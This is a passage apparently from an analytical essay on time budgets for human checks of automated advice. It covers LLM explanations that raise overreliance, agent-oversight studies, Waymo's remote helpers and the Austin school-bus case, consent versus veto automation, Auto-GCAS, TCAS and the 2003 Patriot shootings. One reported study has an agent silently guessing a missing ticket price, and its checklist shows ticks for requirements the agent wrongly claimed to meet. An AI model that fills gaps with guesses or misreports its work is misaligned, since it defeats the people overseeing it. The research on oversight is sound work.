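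Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers but didn't report how long checking took. They also made every wrong route pass through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could see the error. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who were shown this version accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect its own error this reliably could withhold the answer instead.

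Later experiments with language models have been less encouraging, perhaps because a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may have no visible flaw. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, mostly when it was wrong, and didn't make their decisions more accurate.

### Fast summaries and missing facts

Irons and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence in the experiment on AI-generated answers mentioned earlier. Each group of 54 people saw a full news article, three passages from it or an AI's explanation of the answer. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages:

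| Evidence | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The explanation saved about 20 seconds compared with the article but more than doubled the overreliance rate. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, because people who saw the explanation also accepted nearly all the right answers. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups. A designer who measured only speed, accuracy and confidence would probably choose the explanation.

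The researchers had instructed the AI to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one. A neutral summary might mislead people less. All three kinds of evidence worked about equally well for simple facts such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people judged significantly more accurately with the full article than with the explanation. The passages may also have been insufficient for these longer answers, since three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to support them.

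A summary can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. The potassium alert might come with this summary: "Her latest potassium result is 6.8, up from 4.4. She has kidney disease, and high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm." The doctor could check each statement against the record and find nothing wrong. But the summary leaves out the laboratory's note about the damaged sample, and nothing in its wording would prompt the doctor to look for one.

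*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a chatbot that answers questions from a database of food research. A user asked an early version why spinach is good for gout. A table beside the answer listed "gout" among the terms the software had looked up, but not "spinach". The user could discover the failure only by noticing the missing row. The finished system shows the evidence before the answer and links the two. Six researchers with experience in food science used it to trace errors, but they couldn't detect missing information they didn't already know.

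Fixed headings would probably make some omissions easier to notice. If every potassium alert had a line for sample quality and another for the heart tracing, the doctor could spot a blank line faster than she could notice a missing sentence. Like the fixed core of raw data described earlier, fixed headings help only with facts the designer knew to include.

Suspicion can also reduce the time a short answer saves. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with or without an AI assistant. A misleading assistant saved people 24.1% of their time on long videos, less than a helpful one did. On short videos, people took 1.5% longer with the misleading assistant than without one. Some may have distrusted its answers and gone back to the video to check.

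### Two recent interfaces for longer checks

Two experiments from 2026 tested interfaces that help people find the parts of a long text that most need checking. In *U-Lens*, 18 people reviewed AI-written background articles for a teammate and could make only five checks per article. The simpler interface labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The full tool marked doubtful phrases and relations between facts, ranked them, and explained what might be wrong with each. Both used the same method to estimate how likely a statement was to be right.

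The full tool cut the average task time from 28.8 to 22.3 minutes. It clearly helped participants choose what to check, since they used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without an error, compared with 1.75 when they had only the labels. It may not have helped them judge the statements they checked, because the increase in correct judgments from 62.5% to 72.5% could be due to chance.

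Some participants worried about errors in unmarked text. One said of an unmarked sentence that contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Counting wasted checks doesn't measure this problem, because someone can use all five checks on real errors and still let through a serious one that the tool didn't mark.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check the work of an AI agent that searches the web and carries out multi-step tasks. The agent's standard record described each step and included screenshots. In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only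 three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took longest, at 525 seconds on average, against about 390 for each of the others. Participants used each format on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, even though it had gone wrong in the details.

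The researchers then linked the checklist to the detailed record and tested it against the standard display. The average time to find an error fell from 271 to 230 seconds, though the size of the reduction is uncertain because there were so few participants. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77%. Judging from the published averages, participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and the gain came from rejecting fewer right ones. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the standard display.

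The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. Like a confidence figure, the tick was quick to read but relied on the system under review.

Neither experiment involved an emergency. Participants worked at a computer on tasks where a mistake harmed nobody, and those checking the agent had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. A clinician with 60 seconds couldn't finish a check of average length with the U-Lens tool. Most of the time saved probably came from less searching through long text, which a one-line alert doesn't have. Some participants also found the new displays overwhelming or hard to learn, which would matter more to someone with a patient waiting.

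### Layered displays

A layered display shows the most important evidence first and more detail on request. In the U-Lens tool, for example, people first see marked phrases and a ranked list, and can then click on an item for an explanation. But eight of the 18 participants thought the explanations contained too much information or were repetitive. People also get faster with practice. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants used AI to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Explanations slowed participants down at first, but they sped up once they were familiar with the explanations.

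Users can skip the second layer, however. One participant in the sleep study trusted the AI enough to look only at the events it had flagged in the recording. Some users will see only the first layer, so it should include the evidence against the advice.

For the potassium alert, the doctor's time budget determines which layers she can use. The three budgets below are invented:

| Time budget | What the doctor can do | What she loses compared with the longer budget |
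|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Read the relevant parts of the record, get a heart tracing and test a fresh blood sample on a ward analyser | – |
| 60 seconds | Read the laboratory's note, the trend and a short reason, and ask the nurse how the patient is | The fresh sample, the heart tracing and most of the record |
| 5 seconds | Read the advice and one supporting fact | The trend, the reason, the nurse's answer and the chance to choose her own evidence |

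A doctor with 5 seconds to check an alert can catch an error only if the designer has chosen to display the right fact. "Potassium 6.8, confidence 92%" and "Potassium 6.8, sample haemolysed" take about the same time to read, but only the second gives her a reason to doubt the advice. The software can't cancel the alert whenever a sample is damaged, because a patient with kidney disease may really have dangerously high potassium. Someone still has to decide whether to treat the patient or repeat the test first.

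With 60 seconds, the doctor can compare several facts. The jump from 4.4 might make her suspicious even without the laboratory's note, and the nurse might mention that drawing the blood was difficult. But the doctor can't confirm her suspicion yet, because almost everything on the screen depends on the same sample.

In 10 minutes, she can get evidence that doesn't depend on that sample. A normal heart tracing would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out high potassium. A normal result from a fresh sample would show that the alert was wrong. The fresh sample could also reveal errors that wouldn't be visible in any display of the existing record, such as a nurse putting the wrong patient's name on the first tube.

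## Ways to give people more time

A doctor with ten minutes can catch errors that no display would reveal in five seconds, so it can be worth lengthening the time budget. A system can warn people earlier, help them prepare before there is anything to decide, or stop and wait for an answer. Each option has a drawback, often that it takes up someone else's time.

### Earlier alerts and more false alarms

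Software that predicts illness can usually raise the alarm sooner if it accepts weaker evidence, but it then raises more false alarms. In an invented example, a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 (2%) are about to become seriously ill, and can choose an early alert or a later one. Both have a sensitivity of 80%, so each finds 16 of the 20. The early alert has a specificity of 90%, meaning it stays silent for 90% of the patients who are not becoming ill. The later alert uses more data and has a specificity of 98%.

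| | Early alert | Later alert |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms | 98 | 19.6 |
| All alerts | 114 | 35.6 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 45% |
| Checking time at 5 minutes each | 570 minutes | 178 minutes |

The early alert takes an extra 392 minutes of checking, or 24.5 minutes for each ill patient it finds sooner. Whether that time is well spent depends on whether the extra notice saves lives or treatment would work just as well later. The example also overstates the benefit of the early alert, because software with less data would probably miss more of the ill patients too.

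Earlier alerts give more notice before a patient's deadline, but the person checking them may have less time for each one because there are more to check. A nurse on an eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, so even if she did nothing else, she would have only 4.2 minutes for each early alert, compared with more than 13 for each later one. Six out of seven early alerts are also false, so she could learn to dismiss them. If she dismissed a quarter of the true ones unread, she would find 12 ill patients with the early system, fewer than if she checked every alert from a later system.

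A hospital can reduce the share of false alerts by choosing whom to monitor. If 10% of the 1,000 patients were about to become ill, the same early alert would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of the alerts would be true. An alert that is useless on a general ward could therefore be acceptable in intensive care.

A weak warning can also prompt a quick look first instead of a full check. If a one-minute look were enough to clear half of the false alarms, the nurse would spend 114 minutes on quick looks and 325 on full checks of the remaining 65 patients, for a total of 439 minutes instead of 570. This assumes that the quick look never clears a patient who is really ill.

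*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar idea for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An existing AI tool gave each patient a risk score and sent an alert when the score passed a threshold. In the proposed redesign, the software suggests laboratory tests that would reduce uncertainty about the patient's future condition. The risk score only summarizes what is already in the patient's record, so a test result adds new evidence. The hospital has to pay for the tests, most of which are done on patients who are not becoming ill.

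False alarms matter less when people can reject them quickly. The same paper describes a tool that directs pathologists to parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without showing the software's estimate of how likely a tumour is. Its designers set the threshold to miss as little as possible and accepted the extra false alarms. A pathologist who found no tumour in any of the suggested areas could then be fairly sure there was none elsewhere.

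### Advance notice of a takeover

An automated car can announce some takeovers well in advance, such as those at a motorway exit or at roadworks on its map. At 130 km/h, giving one minute's notice means alerting the driver about 2.2 kilometres before the takeover point. The car's own sensors cannot detect anything that far ahead, so the information has to come from a map, a traffic service or another vehicle. Advance notice is not possible for sudden hazards, such as a tyre that has just fallen off a lorry.

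In the few driving experiments that tested advance notice, drivers took over about half a second sooner when they knew a request was coming. But the main purpose of the notice is to let them put down their phones and study the traffic before they have to act. The motorway animations showed that people can need more than 12 seconds to judge other cars' speeds well. A minute's notice leaves plenty of time for that, provided drivers don't spend it finishing what they were doing.

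Advance notices can be false alarms too, for example when the road crew has already left, and repeated false alarms might teach drivers to wait for the real request. A designer can limit the harm by making the notice and the request sound different, so that drivers who have learned to ignore the notice still react to the request.

### Preparing before a decision is needed

Airline pilots already prepare for emergencies that may never happen. If a passenger falls ill or the destination closes, they have to choose another airport and divert to it. They must compare runways, weather, fuel and many other factors. One pilot told Zhang and colleagues, "you only have fuel for half an hour".

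Zhang's team first showed two mock-ups to eight professional pilots (*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, 2025). One ranked the surrounding airports and recommended up to three. The other stayed on the screen throughout the flight and pointed out possible problems at nearby airports, such as heavy rain, but made no recommendations.

The pilots explained that choosing the airport is only one step in a longer process. During normal flight, they keep track of their surroundings and make sure they always have a valid plan B. They wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they didn't want to have to question every recommendation. According to Zhang, this is because a recommendation makes pilots reason backward from an answer to the evidence for it, which adds to the work of making their own decision. Continuous hints let them reason forward from the situation to an answer.

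The team then tested this with 32 professional pilots in a simulated Airbus A320. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet tool and faced three emergencies. The "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning, but it was complicated enough that pilots could hardly tell why it scored one airport higher than another.

| Version | During normal flight | In the emergency | Misled in the third emergency |
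|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Nothing | Airport data | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Hints about possible problems | Hints adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Hints about possible problems | Up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

The most urgent emergency was a passenger's suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. All but one of the pilots chose Casablanca, which was closest. Those who had hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those who had recommendations alone. Many of them had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation without having prepared had to check it first and were no faster than pilots with the plain table.

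The 82-second difference could be due to chance. With eight pilots per version, the plausible range runs from about 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster.

In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, which was sensible except that many other flights would be heading there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool ignored anything not shown in its table, which included traffic. The last column of the table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. Only the difference between recommendations alone and the plain table was statistically significant. Continuous support may have protected some pilots from overreliance, but a difference of two or three people in groups of eight is weak evidence.

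Hints can also mislead. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red, including those in Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots who considered the runways safe still found the colour hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

Preparation also goes out of date. Before the Hamburg closure, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but they ended up needing a convenient airport near their destination. In the remaining scenario, pilots spent several minutes dealing with an engine failure before they could think about where to land. By then the aircraft had moved a long way, so they had to look at the airports again.

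Continuous support moves work earlier but doesn't necessarily reduce it. Zhang and colleagues started timing only when pilots switched the tool to its emergency mode, so their results leave out the time pilots spent preparing. Moving the work earlier is probably worthwhile for pilots, who have attention to spare while cruising, but a trauma team can prepare only in the few minutes before the ambulance arrives.

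The experiment also made preparation unusually worthwhile, because each scenario began a couple of minutes before the emergency and pilots in a study of diversions must have expected something to go wrong. On real flights, nearly all preparation would be for emergencies that don't happen. Pilots might stop reading the hints after a few hundred uneventful flights, and the experiment was too short to test that.

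### Cars that stop and ask

A driverless taxi has no driver to prepare or warn. When it meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, it can slow down or stop and send a question to a person in an operations centre. This is called remote assistance. The helper looks at the scene and answers or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether to use the advice. Helpers normally can't steer or brake, though Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

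In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their helpers. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports how long a message takes to travel one way between car and helper:

| Company | One-way transmission delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds for US centres, 250 for centres abroad |
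| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to helper, 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed |

The senator's office considers these delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But someone steering a moving car needs a much more up-to-date view than someone advising a stationary one, and the office found no research on how much delay makes advice dangerous. Using a centre abroad adds about 0.2 seconds to Waymo's round trip. Waymo wrote to the senator that the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds", and most of that is probably the time the helper takes to respond. The scene can change in that time, so the car has to check its surroundings again before it moves.

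Staffing is likely to matter more than transmission. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This can work because conversations are short and, according to the company's letter, cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a helper replies. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars ask for help, so outsiders can't calculate how much time a helper has for each question. Waymo judges its helpers on handling time as well as correctness, so they may have a reason to hurry even when the car can wait.

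The ratio also works only if cars don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a helper to confirm that they can go. At around 5 p.m., questions rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

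Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. Not all of these involved dark signals, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Still, when a car stops to ask for help, it gives its helper more time but delays everyone behind it.

Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as being without power, so cars there need to ask less often. The first signals had failed by noon, about five hours before the questions became unmanageable, so an earlier warning could have been very useful.

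### The school bus in Austin

Stopping gives a helper time to check, but it doesn't ensure that the check is right. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop-sign arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals.

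An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and the helper answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, without a crash.

The investigators have not given a cause. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo's query, but the investigators describe only the order of events. The senator's office asked whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The preliminary account doesn't cover either point or include the helper's response time.

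Companies told the senator that their software rejects dangerous advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. This safeguard works when the car's sensors can detect the danger, but it is weaker when the software requests help because it can't reliably identify what the sensors detect, since the helper's answer is then meant to resolve that uncertainty.

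Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after earlier incidents with school buses, but the problem continued after January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that investigators added an incident on 25 March to the same inquiry. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator began to examine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. It is unclear how many of those cars had sent a request to a helper first. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the investigators' final report to take 12 to 24 months.

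### What the helper sees and what the car asks

A helper can check only what the screen shows. Waymo's helpers see camera feeds and sensor data, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. Zoox told the senator that its helpers see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can also see the car's planned next move. Investigators have not said what was on the screen in the Austin case. In general, a still image is poor evidence of whether lights are flashing, because it may catch them when they are dark. A few seconds of video would be safer, and a stationary car has time to send it.

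The wording of the question can also make the answer ambiguous. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, that the bus's signals are off, or that the helper can't see any signals. In the last case the car should keep waiting, but it receives the same answer. A company could ask about the bus and the signals separately and let the helper reply "can't tell". It could also require the helper to mark the folded stop arm on the image before the car accepts a "No". Each change would add a few seconds, and someone would have to test whether it reduces errors.

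A wrong "No" is much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting until the bus leaves. The company could therefore act on "Yes" immediately and send every "No" to a second helper. If 20 of 100 daily questions were answered "No" and each recheck took 10 seconds, the rechecks would add 200 seconds of work a day. Two helpers looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake, so the second should see the scene from another camera or a few seconds later.

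## What the system does when nobody answers in time

A stopped taxi can usually wait for a helper's answer, but a fighter jet diving towards a mountain has no time to wait, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do if the pilot doesn't respond.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers can share control of underwater vehicles. Their work is the origin of a ten-step scale of *levels of automation*, which runs from a person doing everything to a computer that ignores the person. The table paraphrases the upper levels from a simplified version in Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*:

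| Level | What the computer does | Result if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests an action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Acts unless a person stops it within a set time | It acts when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It has already acted |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It has already acted |
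| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | It has already acted |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | It has already acted |

Level 5 is the *consent rule* and level 6 is the *veto rule*. From level 7 upwards, a person can at best undo the action. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) also describes a level 6.5, at which the computer announces an action as it carries it out, to avoid surprising the operator.

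The same machine can operate at several levels of automation. The Aegis defence system on warships has one mode in which an operator must press the fire button and another in which the system fires without anyone's approval, because the operator may not have time to act.

### Comparing consent and veto

Under either rule, a person who finishes checking in time decides what happens. If the check is unfinished, the default decides.

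Suppose software can stop an infusion pump that seems to be giving a patient an overdose. An alarm is true with probability q, and a nurse finishes a correct check in time with probability r. The average losses per alarm are

loss with consent = q × (1 − r) × cost of not acting

loss with veto = (1 − q) × (1 − r) × cost of acting wrongly

With q = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the two weights are 0.36 and 0.04. For every 100 alarms, the consent rule lets 36 overdoses continue, while the veto rule wrongly stops the drug 4 times. The veto rule is better unless stopping a needed drug is more than nine times as harmful as letting an overdose continue.

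The factor (1 − r) appears in both losses, so it doesn't affect which rule is better. The veto rule is better whenever the harm from acting wrongly, divided by the harm from not acting, is less than q / (1 − q). But r still affects the size of the loss. If a clearer display raised r to 0.9, the 36 continuing overdoses would fall to 9 and the 4 wrong stops to 1.

The value of q can be much lower. It was 14% for the early hospital alerts in the previous section's example, so a veto rule would be better there only if treating a patient unnecessarily did less than about a sixth as much harm as missing an ill one.

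The cancellation also assumes that nurses finish checking true and false alarms equally often. A false alarm may take longer to check, because the nurse has to find out what is wrong with it. If nurses finished 70% of checks on true alarms and 40% on false ones, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.06, and the break-even cost ratio would fall from 9 to 4.5.

### When the check itself can be wrong

Nurses who finish checking can still make the wrong decision. Suppose they reject 5% of true alarms and accept 30% of false ones. For every 100 alarms, the results are then:

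| Rule | Overdose continues | Needed drug stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 38.7 | 1.8 |
| Veto | 2.7 | 5.8 |

Mistakes in finished checks add the same amount to both rows, so both rules have larger losses than before, but the difference between them is unchanged. The veto rule still prevents 36 overdoses and causes 4 wrong stops.

That holds only if nurses check equally well under both rules, and they may not. Agreeing with the software under a veto rule takes no effort, so nurses might do it more often. If they accepted 60% of false alarms instead of 30%, the veto rule would wrongly stop the drug 7.6 times, and the break-even cost ratio would fall to about 6.2.

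A consent rule can fail in the opposite way if hurried people approve alarms they haven't checked. If every nurse who ran out of time pressed "yes", the consent rule would have the same results as the veto rule. People can also fail to switch on automation when they need it. Inagaki cites an experiment in which tired participants were less likely to do so, even when they were supposed to.

The veto rule has a drawback too, because it delays action on a true alarm until the veto window closes. If a nurse confirms an overdose 4 seconds into a 10-second window, an "act now" button would save the other 6 seconds. Inagaki also describes a computer simulation of levels 5, 6 and 7 for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, with conventional automation. Level 6 had the shortest expected time to complete the task, but level 7 was best for the operators' mental workload.

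The default can also be a smaller action that does less harm if the alarm is false. The pump could slow to a safe rate while the nurse checks. Similarly, a car approved under UN Regulation 157 makes a controlled stop if its driver doesn't respond.

### Who should decide to abandon a takeoff

When an engine fails during the takeoff run, the standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is still below a speed called V1 and to continue if it has reached V1. This speed depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. Inagaki points out that pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to stop.

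Inagaki compared ways of assigning this decision with a probability model. In the model, the sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot can misjudge whether the engine has failed or be unable to decide. This is realistic, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Wrong and late decisions have costs that vary with the situation. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert and found that the best decision-maker depends on speed:

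- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed.
- Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

Hesitation matters most near V1 because the aircraft keeps accelerating while the pilot thinks. At 70 metres per second, it covers 140 metres in two seconds, and a pilot who then decides to stop may have too little runway left. By that point, the time budget for checking the alert has effectively run out. If stopping still requires the pilot's decision, the takeoff continues by default.

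Inagaki concludes that this decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. This is a mathematical result, and it holds only as far as the model's probabilities and losses are realistic. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) had already argued more generally against always keeping a human in control, using a model in which operators might distrust a warning system.

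A better display could help pilots decide faster. Pilots have to interpret an "Engine failure" message, because it means they should stop before V1 but continue after it. Inagaki's analysis suggested that if pilots always make the final decision, they need a display that reads "Go" or "Abort" instead. In a later experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer. An "Abort" message also recommends an action without showing any evidence the pilot could check.

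Designers sometimes delay an alarm that pilots could not safely act on. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until, for example, the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1.

### Fighter jets that wait until the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. It is conventional automation, not AI. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot was disoriented or unconscious. Six earlier warning systems had not changed the accident rate. An incapacitated pilot can't respond to a warning, and some warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

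The Air Force Research Laboratory had pilots fly towards the ground at many angles to find out how close they would go. They did not want to get within about 1.5 seconds of impact. Engineers designed Auto-GCAS to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too short for a pilot to recover the aircraft unaided. It rolls the jet upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

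Before it acts, the system shows converging arrows on the pilot's display and sounds a warning. Inagaki classes the system as level 4 while the pilot responds and level 6 once the computer takes over. Nobody could check a warning in half a second, but pilots can keep control by pulling up earlier or disabling the system. They can also end the automatic recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

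Waiting helps here because it raises q. Several seconds before impact, a dive may well be a deliberate attack on a ground target, but hardly any pilot is still diving on purpose with under a second of reaction time left. An unnecessary pull-up may spoil an attack, but failing to pull up usually kills the pilot. When the pilot is unconscious, r is zero, so a consent rule would never save the aircraft. Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who lost consciousness from the force of a turn and was less than four seconds from death when the system recovered the jet.

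The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System gave avoiding false warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. That order makes sense if pilots switch off systems that annoy them, because the system can't prevent a crash when it is off. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

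The jet loses nothing by waiting because it has a sharp deadline, but a transfusion system that waited in the same way would harm the patient.

### Collision advisories that pilots may not follow

Airliners carry a conventional traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. According to Inagaki, this instruction, called a resolution advisory, comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and pilots are supposed to respond within 5 seconds. On most airliners the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, so TCAS is at level 4 and the manoeuvre doesn't happen if nobody responds.

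Pilots can hardly check an advisory in 5 seconds, and acting on their own judgement can be worse than doing nothing. The collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew followed its advisory to descend and the other also descended, although its advisory was to climb. IATA, the airlines' association, now says pilots must follow an advisory promptly even if it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instruction.

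Many pilots do not follow TCAS advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, the crew either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. More pilots were complying 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of advisories were still not flown correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, puts the share of pilots who manoeuvred in the opposite direction at 34%.

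Radar shows what an aircraft did, but not why. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation behind the study, says it is "not well placed" to determine whether these responses reduced safety. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that professional pilots will respond correctly within 5 seconds.

Airbus changed the default on some aircraft. According to 50 Sky Shades, the A380 and A350 can fly the avoidance manoeuvre without pilot action, partly because Airbus feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. Airbus recommends that other crews practise the warning procedure both with and without this function.

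### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system requires an operator to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, a psychologist, led the Army's research into operator vigilance after Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

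The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

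A minute could have been enough for the crew to check the target, but they lacked the evidence to do so. The Tornado's identification system had a fault and did not reply to Patriot's encrypted signal. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could therefore reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, and they had a poor picture of the surrounding traffic.

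After this shooting, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This turned the veto rule into an improvised consent rule, with no button that clearly meant "fire".

Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer in charge, the tactical director, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. Because Patriot was still in automatic mode, the order counted as consent to fire, and the first available launcher fired a missile. Hawley explains that the missile searched for the target, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it.

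Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, according to Defense Science Board (2005), a report by advisers to the US Defense Department. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. If Patriot had misclassified one flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

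According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) were friendly-fire incidents. That makes q about 0.82 for the shots Patriot fired, and the break-even ratio 4.5. But this average combines two kinds of alarm. Nine of the ten targets that crews engaged as ballistic missiles were real, while the only supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case can't establish a rate, but the British inquiry concluded that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were far too broad for the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Army could have used a veto rule for ballistic missiles and a consent rule for anti-radiation missiles.

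### Who is responsible for an unfinished check

A veto rule can leave a person answerable for an action they had no time to check. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F-18 case for not stopping the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley thought this unjustified because the board already knew what the target was, and the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley also argues that the legal requirement for "positive human control" of such weapons often means little more than having someone sit at the console.

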